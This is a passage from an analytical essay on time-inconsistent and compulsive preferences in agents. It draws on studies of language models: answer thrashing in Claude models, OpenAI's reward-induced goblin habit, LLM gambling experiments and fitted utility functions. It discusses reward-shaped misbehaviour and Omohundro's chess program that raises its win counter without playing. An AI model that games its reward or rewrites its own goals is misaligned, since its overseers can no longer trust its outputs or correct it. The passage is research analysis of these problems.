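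Suppose the rewrite takes effort worth 1 on the day the agent does it. On Monday the agent values the 30 at 2 more than the 16, so rewriting itself that day would leave it 1 better off. Waiting until Tuesday morning looks better, at 1.5, because on Monday the agent counts Tuesday's effort at only half. But on Tuesday it values the 16 more than the 30 and no longer wants the rewrite. An agent that foresees this will do the rewrite on Monday. An agent that 
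expects to prefer the 16 on Tuesday, but wrongly expects to be willing to rewrite itself that morning, will put the rewrite off and never do it.

### Which drive does the editing

If the agent's preferences form a cycle, like those of the scholar who kept paying the dean, it is less clear what the agent would count as an improvement. After going around the cycle once, it could conclude that one of the swaps was a mistake. But as Grace points out, it could also conclude that losing the money was good, since it approved each of the exchanges that made up the loss. She doubts that a truly incoherent creature must, by its own standards, want to reform.

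The problem can spread to other things the agent values. If the agent is indifferent between an apple and $1 in some trades, and between an apple and $2 in others, then it doesn't mind a series of trades that turns $2 into $1. More such trades can turn any sum into any other, or into anything money can buy, so those preferences give the agent no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

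The agent can also compare what it has now with what it had three swaps ago, and see that it is back where it started with less money. Money helps with most of its other aims, so many of its preferences count against going around again. That is probably why people who notice such a circle usually stop. But the agent will stop for this reason only if it gives this comparison more authority than the three it acted on, which depends on how it works. Pressure from its designers is more dependable, because they prefer some outcomes to others and have their own reasons to remove the cycle. If they remove it, the agent ends up with a ranking that suits them, whatever its own preferences would have favored.

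Hyperbolic discounters avoid this difficulty, because on any one day they have a single coherent ranking that determines whether to rewrite. Their problem is that on each day they would choose to preserve that day's ranking. An agent that gains access to its code on Monday permanently keeps Monday's weights, and one that gains access on Tuesday keeps Tuesday's. If both are later offered 16 on Thursday or 21 on Friday, the first waits for the 21 and the second takes the 16. The coherence argument favors neither agent, so predicting what the repaired agent will do requires knowing when it was repaired.

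An agent's drives may disagree about how to make its preferences consistent. Suppose the three drives that ranked the payment streams X, Y and Z vote on which of them should control the agent permanently. The drive that counts only the first day would choose Z, the middle one X, and the most patient one Y. Voting for a drive therefore amounts to voting for a stream, and the majorities form the same cycle as before. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. Omohundro may well be right that such an agent would benefit from a single utility function, but majority voting among its drives doesn't determine which one.

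Drives with vetoes can get stuck for a different reason. Grace imagines two couples in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit there, but the second can't leave because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. She expects the second couple to reach an agreement eventually and drive off, and Wentworth and Lorell's contract with a coin toss shows how they might. But if an agent can rewrite itself only when all its drives consent, a drive that gains from the deadlock can veto the rewrite too.

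A compulsive agent has a clearer reason to repair itself than any of these. Bernheim and Rangel's addict prefers abstaining even in the hot mode, so none of her preferences count against the change. With weak cues, her best plan was an evening at home, worth 2.4. Deleting the hot mode would let her go to the party without risk, worth 5. She would also need to succeed only once, while in the cold mode, whereas locks and clinics have to work every time.

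She would need access to the process that turns a cue into an action, though, and a machine that could rewrite its goals might still lack that. Access could also make things worse. Omohundro describes a chess program whose utility function is to maximize the number in a memory register that is supposed to count its wins. A subprogram might propose raising the number without playing chess, which he compares to an alcoholic taking a drink. If something like the hot mode could reach the code first, it might rewrite the code to make the supply permanent.

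### Learners with unusual discounting

Most of this reasoning is about machines nobody has built, but researchers have studied simpler learning agents whose discounting isn't exponential. In Lattimore and Hutter's worst case, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent cares only about the current step and the next one. At the first step it decides to wait for the 2/3, at the second it decides to wait for the 3/4, and it keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step.

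Foresight helps here even if the agent doesn't rewrite its preferences. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's selves as players in a game, each choosing one action based on what later selves will do. A self should wait if the next one will collect. Otherwise it should collect, because any later reward lies beyond its horizon. The selves can therefore settle on collecting at odd steps or at even steps. Either is much better than collecting nothing, but the theory doesn't determine which they will choose. Lattimore and Hutter see this as a further reason to build agents with consistent discounting.

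Economists and mathematicians continued to work on such games. *Being serious about non-commitment* applies this approach to an agent that acts in continuous time, and *Portfolio Time Consistency and Utility Weighted Discount Rates* (2024) applies it to an investor. The investor looks for a strategy that no self would gain by abandoning for a very short time if later selves follow it. These agents plan around the disagreements between their selves but don't remove them. In 2019, Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no models in which an agent could pay to make its preferences consistent.

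Lattimore and Hutter also give a reason to expect the pressure toward coherence to fade. They prove that the differences between the weights an agent uses at different times limit how much its first self loses through later changes of plan, so tiny differences, such as rounding errors, cause only tiny losses. An agent that has removed most of its inconsistency may therefore have little to gain from removing the rest. Even a large inconsistency can be harmless in practice. Many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, so they have the same kind of moving horizon as the agent that waits forever. Lattimore and Hutter note that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games reward waiting in that way.

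Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, designed a learner to discount hyperbolically. Standard methods need a constant discount factor because they estimate the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus a fixed fraction of the next situation's value. The new learner makes many such estimates at once, each with a different factor, and combines them in a weighted sum. This works because exponential discount curves, averaged over factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, give the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+t).

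The first test was a choice between paths, where path i took i² steps and gave a reward of i at the end. On each run, the agent faced a constant but unknown risk of dying at every step. The hyperbolic learner's estimates of the path values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential learner. When the risk came from a different distribution than the hyperbolic learner's formula assumed, the errors were close, at 0.235 for the hyperbolic learner and 0.266 for the best exponential learner.

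They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong learner for Atari video games, which improved its scores on 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned the same set of estimates and acted on an exponentially discounted one did about equally well. The improvement came from learning over several horizons, and acting hyperbolically made no significant difference. Designers choosing between these two learners by score would have had no reason to prefer the time-consistent one.

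The unknown risk also changes how to interpret the rewrite. Suppose an agent thinks its chance of surviving each period is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. Its overall chance of surviving one period is 70%, and of surviving two is 53%, the same weights that came from averaging a patient and an impatient drive. Surviving a period is evidence that the risk is low, so the agent should then raise the probability of the safer case from 50% to 64%. Millner and Heal's formula gives the patient drive the same 64% weight after one period.

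The same thing happens with the full hyperbolic formula. If an agent discounts by 1/(1+t) because it is unsure of the risk, then after surviving m periods its chance of surviving t more is (1+m)/(1+t+m). This is Miller and Yampolskiy's new formula multiplied by the constant 1+m, which doesn't affect any choice. Such an agent would become consistent by learning from its own survival, without deciding to edit its preferences. An agent that simply cares less about later rewards learns nothing relevant by surviving, so it would still need to rewrite its preferences. Fedus and colleagues' learner restarts its count of delays at every step and doesn't make this correction. Their test with the paths couldn't reveal the problem because the agent made only one choice in each run.

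## A language model that writes the answer it has just rejected

Fedus and colleagues chose their learner's discount curve, but training can also give a system tendencies that nobody chose. In 2026, two AI companies reported this in large language models, which produce text one short piece at a time. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of writing, then use methods including reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. One company's model kept writing an answer that its own reasoning had ruled out, while the other company's models mentioned goblins more and more often.

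### Twenty-four on one line, 48 on the next

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and behavior, quotes part of the model's reasoning about the area of a triangle. The model reached the equation −½S = −12, so S is 24. It then wrote that the area was 48, noticed the mistake, wrote 48 again and added, "I keep writing 48 by accident." After several more attempts, it wrote that it would give 48 because its fingers were possessed. Its final answer derived S = 24 and then gave the area as 48 on the next line. Anthropic calls this behavior answer thrashing.

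The label for this training problem was wrong: it was 48, and the correct answer was 24. A program scores the model's answer by comparing it with the label and gives a higher reward if they match. This normally encourages the model to reason well and report the result. Here, sound reasoning that ended in 24 received a lower reward than any response that ended in 48. Training therefore strengthened a direct link from this problem to 48, while still rewarding correct arithmetic on other problems.

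Anthropic's researchers found signs of this link inside the model. They used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) that contributed to it. The graph traced the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still processing the problem. The researchers also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, to part of the problem statement. It produced the description "Classic geometry problem recognition" and gave 48 as the standard answer. Both methods suggest that the model had memorized the answer, although they explain only this one transcript.

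A simplified calculation shows why checking the arithmetic again might not help. A language model assigns a score to each possible next piece of text, and adding 1 to a score makes that piece about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the derivation adds 3 to the score of 24 and the memorized link adds 5 to the score of 48. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely to write 48 as 24, and has a 12% chance of writing 24. If each attempt were independent, there would be a better than even chance that the first five all failed. Checking the derivation again might raise the 3, but it wouldn't change the 5.

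### Later models

Two months later, Anthropic estimated that answer thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. This was about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about one in 3,000 for the older model. Anthropic also revised its explanation, because wrong labels did not account for every case. In one example, the model was trying to write UseDefaultIfEmpty in some code and repeatedly produced UseFieldNameByDefault. Memorizing a common sequence seems to be enough to cause the problem, even without a wrong label. The model usually recovered and gave the right output, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

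Anthropic did not see this behavior in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and does not expect it to occur at an appreciable rate in real use of either model. This expectation is plausible for memorized answers, since users will rarely pose a problem that was labeled wrongly in the model's training data. It is less obvious for names in code, which may come up anywhere.

One exception occurred outside training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes safeguards that changed the model's capabilities while it was running, to prevent its use in developing rival frontier language models. Early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning in deployed copies of Mythos 5 that resembled answer thrashing. The version that Anthropic launched didn't have this effect, and the company later replaced it with one that sends requests for such work to a weaker model.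 So something other than memorization may be able to make a model's output contradict its reasoning.

Some behavior that looks like thrashing is indecision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 quotes the model marking its decision on a programming question "FINAL" and then repeatedly reopening the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model switching 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5, two defensible answers to a probability problem. The model had noted that 2/5 used more of the problem's setup, while 1/3 made the problem well-posed. Because it hadn't settled on either answer, neither went against its evaluation. A coin toss would have been a reasonable way to choose here, but not in the triangle case, where the reasoning clearly favored 24.

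Indecision is also much more common than thrashing. Anthropic found that responses with ten or more reversals exceeded 10% early in Opus 4.8's training but never rose above 4% in Opus 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the lowest rate of any model measured. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often thrashing occurs. Broken training problems also explain little of Mythos 5.1's visible struggle. Anthropic attributes only about 1% of its expressions of distress in training to broken or impossible tasks, and the rest to tasks that were hard or hard to verify.

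### Whether the model rejects 48

The triangle transcript is a good example of compulsive behavior, in which an agent acts against its own evaluation. The model wrote 48 immediately after writing that 24 was correct, and it described the 48 as a mistake.

The final answer contains a correct derivation of 24, followed by 48, and the internal evidence suggests that the two numbers have separate sources. This evidence of a conflict doesn't depend on the model's remark about its fingers. The model has no fingers, so the remark can't be an accurate report of what went wrong, and the model may only be imitating people who have made a slip. For Goldstein's heroin user, by contrast, the evidence of a conflict is mostly his own testimony.

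A more serious difficulty is that training rewarded the model for writing 48. If the model values reward, 48 was the right answer by its own standards. But a model that had learned the label and valued only reward would have had no reason to keep correcting itself. A more natural reading is that training produced two tendencies, one to report what a derivation shows and another to write 48 for this problem. Since the model argued only for 24, that answer is more plausibly its evaluation.

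In an interview about answer thrashing, one copy of Opus 4.6 told Anthropic that something "external to its reasoning" overrides the model's computation. That is a fair description if "external" means outside the chain of written steps, though the memorized link is part of the same network that does the arithmetic. The episode also differs from Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode. In hot mode, a cue keeps the addict from considering her options, whereas the model keeps comparing the two answers while it writes the wrong one.

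One could test this interpretation by showing the model two finished solutions to the triangle problem, one ending in 24 and the other in 48, and asking which is correct. If it chose 24, the fault would lie in producing the answer. If it chose 48, the wrong label would have changed its judgment too, which would weaken the case for calling the behavior compulsive.

### A reward for playfulness

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that involved no such struggle. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. This didn't seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4.

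Users could select a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it. The instructions explained part of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it.

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, though nobody had intended it to.

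That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it didn't immediately explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions over the course of training, both with and without the instructions. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, which suggests that the habit had spread from one to the other. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could strengthen it:

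1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers mention goblins or similar creatures.
3. The model then produces more such answers during training.
4. Developers use some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
5. This makes the model still more likely to mention creatures.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

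The loop also explains why removing the reward might not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of answers mention a goblin and each round of reward and imitation multiplies that share by 1.5. After four rounds, the share is about 5%. If developers then drop the reward but keep using the model's answers as examples, the next model may still learn to mention goblins in 5% of its answers. To lower the share, they also have to change the examples.

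OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. In Codex, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 to suppress the creatures, and it published a command for users who preferred to keep them.

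Nothing in this account suggests that the models judged a goblin to be out of place and mentioned it anyway. The behavior was a habit and doesn't meet the definition of compulsive. It would meet the definition if a model kept mentioning goblins after concluding that an answer shouldn't contain one, for example because an instruction ruled them out.

### What could be exploited, and who would fix it

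If Opus 4.6 answered 48 every time on the triangle problem, its final answers alone could look consistent, because they would fit a utility function that ranks 48 highest on this problem and the correct answer highest on others. If preferences are dispositions to choose, as Bales reads them, the model would prefer to write 48. That description might predict the model's next answer better than its reasoning does, but it doesn't explain why the model keeps trying to correct itself.

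Such a model could still lose money because of this conflict. Suppose a quizmaster pays £10 for a correct answer to the triangle problem and charges £2 for each chance to replace a wrong one. With the invented scores above, another attempt has a 12% chance of success, so it is worth only about £1.20. A model that expects to write whatever it has worked out will pay the £2, write 48 again, and probably pay several more times. Like a sophisticated discounter, a model that correctly predicts its own output will avoid the repeated fees but still have the fault.

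It might also work around the fault, for instance by having a calculator program submit its result directly, which would serve as a commitment device. If no such tool is available and a wrong answer is worse than a blank, the best choice is to leave the answer blank. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's occasional empty lists as the model giving up, and there is no evidence that the model leaves them blank because it has compared the two outcomes.

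The goblin habit can't be exploited in a comparable way, because it involves no cycle or reversal. We could call the models coherent by assigning them a little utility for each creature they mention, but an agent that pursued mentions as a goal should also steer conversations toward folklore, or choose tasks that give it an excuse to bring up goblins. OpenAI reported no such behavior. It measured how often the words appeared, and its results fit a habit of phrasing that is strongest when the instructions call for playfulness. Rewarding one style of answer had produced a habit that served no wider goal and also appeared outside the setting where it had been rewarded.

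Grace's conditions for an agent to make itself coherent include noticing the problem and being able to fix it. In the triangle transcript, the model detected the problem and tried to correct it but couldn't remove the memorized link. The OpenAI models apparently had nothing to detect, since a goblin metaphor didn't conflict with anything they were trying to do. The habit grew between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, even as the models became more capable. Codex helped with the comparison that revealed the cause, but OpenAI decided the habit was a fault and worked to remove it.

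Developers can remove only what they notice, and an open conflict is easier to notice than a habit that shows no conflict. Anthropic sometimes used signs of frustration in its models' transcripts to find and fix badly posed training tasks. Mentions of goblins came with no such signs, and a single one could pass for a charming choice of words. OpenAI recognized the pattern only after users and employees had seen enough of them to start counting.

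## Language models that gamble and choose between now and later

A wrong answer or a stray mention of a goblin appears within a single response, so it doesn't show how a model's choices change over a series of decisions. To study that, researchers have let language models bet repeatedly on a slot machine. Others have asked models to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Both kinds of study find behavior that resembles human impulsiveness, but few test whether a model reverses an earlier preference.

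### A slot machine with adjustable stakes

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models $100 each to play a slot machine that paid three times the stake with 30% probability. A bet loses 10% of the stake on average (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1), so a player who wants to maximize expected winnings should not bet at all. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose a stake from $5 to $100 each round. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, under 32 versions of the instructions.

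| Model | Bankrupt with $10 stakes | Bankrupt with its own stakes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% |

Two of their measures use r, the share of its balance that the model bets. Extreme betting is the fraction of rounds in which r is at least a half. It rose from almost zero to about 20% when models chose their own stakes. Loss chasing is the average, over all losses followed by another decision, of

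max(0, (next r − r) / r)

After a single loss, the share of the balance that models bet rose by 58% on average when they could choose their stakes and by 10% when the stakes were fixed. This doesn't prove that the models raised their bets, because the share also rises when a player repeats the same bet after a loss. A player who bets $10 out of $100, loses and bets $10 again has gone from 10% to 11.1% of the balance, a rise of 11%. With a steady bet of $37, the rise would be 59%. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the measure as exposure to risk after a loss. They use "addiction-like" only to describe behavior and don't claim that a model feels craving or withdrawal.

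### One stake or a new one every round

When bet sizes aren't fixed, a model can choose its bet, choose a new one after a loss, and choose from a wider range. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lee and colleagues added these freedoms to LLaMA's game one at a time to separate their effects.

| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average stake | Rounds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
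| The environment, at $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

When LLaMA could revise its stake, it made smaller bets but many more of them. It staked about $490 per game in the third condition, for an expected loss of $49, compared with about $7 in each of the first two.

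This looks like time inconsistency, with the single choice of stake acting as a weak commitment device. Freedom to revise the stake couldn't leave an agent with one stable ranking worse off by its own standards, because it could keep its first stake in every round and stop when it would have stopped anyway. But nobody asked LLaMA beforehand what it wanted to do after a loss, so there is no recorded preference for its later bets to contradict. Its options after a loss also differed. A model that loses a fixed stake of $70 has $30 left and must bet all of it to continue, while a model with a revisable stake can bet $5. A player with stable preferences might therefore quit when the stake is fixed and continue when it can be revised.

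A control experiment on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same weakness. In one version of the game the model had to bet a fixed amount every round, and in the other it could bet any amount up to that maximum. Averaged over the three models, letting the model choose raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 percentage points when the maximum was $10 and by 45 points when it was $70. Since the chosen bets were smaller on average, larger bets can't explain the difference. But with the $70 maximum, GPT-4o-mini never bet again after a first loss when the bet was fixed, and always bet again when it could choose a smaller bet.

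The models' own targets come closer to an earlier preference. In a second experiment, the same six models chose among losing investments or left the game. Prompts that told a model to set itself a goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Under those prompts, the models raised a stated target during play in 25–37% of games. If an agent plans to stop at $150 but aims for $200 once it has $150, it has gone back on its plan without learning anything the plan didn't allow for. In the four models run on companies' servers, the goal prompts also made it more common to raise a target after the balance had reached it. This is the best sign of a reversal in the gambling experiments, although a target that a model mentions in passing may not have been a plan.

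### Arithmetic, a taste for risk or imitation

Accepting a bet that loses money on average violates none of the four axioms. An agent can prefer such a bet if it values large sums highly enough. The bet isn't a money pump either, because the casino isn't certain to profit from any one player. But an agent with that preference would play differently from LLaMA. To turn $100 into $300, it should stake everything at once, which works 30% of the time. Betting $10 at a time until it has $300 or nothing works only about 8% of the time, because each extra bet loses a tenth of the stake on average.

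Missing information about the odds explains little of the bankruptcy. When the prompt stated both the payout and the chance of winning, LLaMA still went bankrupt in 79% of games where it chose its own stakes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 32%. These prompts also tended to include more instructions of other kinds, such as to set a goal. Among prompts with the same number of instructions, giving the full odds lowered the bankruptcy rate by 5 to 8 percentage points.

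Telling the models what followed from the odds helped much more. In an added instruction, Lee and colleagues told them that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximize expected value. When the models could choose their stakes, up to $70, bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the instruction. The instruction supplied both a calculation and an aim, so we can't tell which one a model had lacked. But the results suggest that no strong pull toward betting persisted in Gemini and Gemma once they had both. LLaMA may have had such a pull, or a model of its size may simply have failed to use the instruction. Calling its behavior compulsive would require evidence that it bet when its own reasoning favored stopping.

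Lee and colleagues tested for imitation by putting an example game in the prompt, in which a player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. Only Gemini with free stakes clearly responded, going bankrupt in 52% of games after the reckless example and 21% after the cautious one. They conclude that imitation explains little of the effect of free stakes. That holds for copying an example in the prompt, but models have also learned from many stories about gamblers, and these prompts told them they were in a casino. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the economic identity that a prompt assigned to GPT-4.1 strongly affected how long it gambled. The model's stated beliefs changed little with experience, and its stated risk scores didn't predict its bets in the expected direction. This fits a model playing a character better than one chasing its losses.

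All six models in the slot-machine study are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested some newer ones on single choices between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-4o-mini, which was also in the slot-machine study, gambled in 54% of the trials where the gamble was worth less on average than the sure amount. GPT-5.2 did so in 3%, Gemini 3 Flash in 6%, Grok 4.3 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%. Progress wasn't steady, since *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gambled more than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more than GPT-4, when the choice involved losses. The newer models seem to have mostly stopped making the error in arithmetic. But a single gamble gives a model no earlier loss to win back, so these results don't show whether the newer models would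 stop after losing.

### How patient language models are

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) tested time preference more directly in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They gave several models a questionnaire that psychologists use on people, with 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. They then fitted a hyperbolic curve in which a reward t days away has weight 1/(1 + kt), so a higher k means less patience. Earlier research had estimated k at 0.013 for ordinary adults and 0.025 for heroin users. For the Claude and Gemini models tested, k was 0.0016, and for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it was 0.0025. At these rates, $100 due in 30 days is worth $72 today to an ordinary adult and $95 to Claude.

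Qwen3-4B no longer looked patient when the researchers used a different method, raising the later sum until the model switched to it, up to twenty times the immediate one. The switching points implied an average k of 0.076, thirty times the questionnaire's figure. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it never switched on 17 of the 27 questions, even choosing $31 today over $620 in a week. Playing a heroin user, it once wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then chose $280 in 19 days. The answer contradicted the reasoning, as in Claude's triangle problem, but here the answer was more sensible than the reasoning.

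Other studies disagree on whether a discount curve describes models' choices at all. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various multiples of it in 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential one did not, and the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), however, most models, including several trained to reason at length, did not show the basic pattern that either curve requires, in which a later reward becomes more attractive when it is larger or the wait is shorter.

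Prompts also make a large difference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that favored the future or the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt was future-oriented, but they adjusted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for. One model explained an answer by saying it was imitating human hyperbolic discounters, so a good hyperbolic fit may describe the people a model has read about.

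Rios-Sialer and colleagues also checked whether 30 models made the same choices when the wording changed. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. With no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 88% of the time, mostly regardless of the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first, so its answers are weak evidence of how patient it is.

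In other prompts, the money had to arrive by a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 met. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose it almost every time, whereas a later version of Qwen3-4B nearly always chose the option listed first. The researchers suspect that the Claude models apply a fixed ten-year cutoff instead of reasoning about the deadline. The larger sum arrived after exactly ten years, so that cutoff gives the right answer for every shorter deadline. Varying the arrival date would be a better test.

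The same researchers changed this Qwen model's preference by adding to its internal activity a pattern that separated short-term from long-term answers. At the most effective setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Subtracting the pattern made the model's advice on open-ended questions focus more on immediate measures, and adding or subtracting too much of it made the text incoherent. The pattern worked best several layers before the layer where it was easiest to detect. Lee and colleagues similarly found that in LLaMA and Gemma, a pattern that predicted risky betting did not change how much the models staked, but one built from the difference between bold and cautious bets did.

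### Impatience and reversal

None of these measurements of patience shows a preference reversing. An exponential discounter never reverses its preferences, however impatient it is, while a hyperbolic discounter reverses some of them even if it is patient. An agent with Claude's k of 0.0016 might be offered a choice between a smaller sum in a year and $100 a month after that. If the smaller sum is between $95.42 and $97.06, the agent will plan to wait for the $100 but take the smaller sum when it comes due. With the human k of 0.013, this happens for any sum between about $72 and $94. A lower k makes reversals rarer and less costly but doesn't eliminate them. Similarly, adding a long-term pattern to Qwen's activity might make Qwen more patient without making it more consistent.

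In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested for a reversal more directly. They asked models to choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, and between a similar pair of sums with the smaller one available immediately. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human answers every time, waiting for the larger sum only when both were distant. Llama 3 70B did so 93% of the time and GPT-4 never did. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the question comes from a well-known review of research on discounting, so some of them may have been repeating a textbook pattern.

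Both questions were also in the same prompt, so no time passed between the answers. They show that a day's delay matters less when it is further off. But Miller and Yampolskiy's discounter, which rewrites its formula to keep Monday's weights, would give the same two answers on Monday and still wait when the distant pair came due. The answers imply a later reversal only if the agent measures every delay from the current day, which a questionnaire given once can't establish.

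Two benchmarks test choices as time passes, at least within a conversation. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), a model chooses at each step between taking a small reward immediately and continuing to wait for a larger one. The small reward is always immediate and the remaining wait keeps getting shorter, so under both the exponential and the hyperbolic formula, if waiting was worthwhile at the start, it is more worthwhile later. A model that waits for ten minutes and then gives in, with no new information, is therefore inconsistent in a way that neither formula explains.

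A test for hyperbolic reversal has to start with both rewards in the future. An experimenter could offer a model 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, record its choice on Monday, and let it choose again on Tuesday. The model would know only from the text that a day had passed. In a new conversation it would have no record of Monday's choice, while in a continuing one it might repeat that choice because it could read it. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the record affects the second choice. If the model reversed only in new conversations, its consistency would depend on the record, and a trader who could start a new conversation could exploit the model as if it were a naive discounter.

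## Whether a language model's choices follow one ranking

Two conflicting answers are enough to show a reversal, but to find out whether a model has anything like a utility function, researchers collect thousands of its choices and check whether one ranking of outcomes fits them. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claimed in *Utility Engineering* that larger language models make choices that fit one ranking better, and that they increasingly act on it. If so, the conclusion of the coherence argument is coming true, at least roughly, for systems that nobody designed to have a utility function. Studies from 2026 support a weaker claim, because one ranking can predict most of a model's choices even when several rankings produced them, and a model may make no extra effort to bring about an outcome it ranks highly.

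### Fitting a utility function to pairwise choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as having no preference.

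A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers therefore gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². On each occasion, the outcome's utility is a random draw from a bell curve around its average, and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. This formula, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, gives the probability of choosing x over y:

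P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of ½. The model then picks x over y 84% of the time, y over z 84% of the time, and x over z 98% of the time.

Fitting the function means finding the averages and variances that best match the recorded answers. To test the fit, the researchers held back some pairs and measured the share in which the model usually picked the outcome with the higher average. This accuracy rose with the size of the model, and cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce.

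Larger models also came closer to maximizing expected utility. Their fitted utility for a gamble was close to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as when the gamble depended on who would win the 2028 US presidential election. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

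High accuracy on held-back pairs is weaker evidence for a single ranking than it seems, because it depends only on which outcome the model picks more often. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C in 60% of its answers and B, C, A in 40%. It picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 60% of the time. The ranking A, B, C correctly predicts the more common choice in all three pairs, even though the model followed it in only 60% of its answers. A varied list of outcomes also makes high accuracy easier to achieve, since almost any sensible ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid strike.

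### Several rankings in one model

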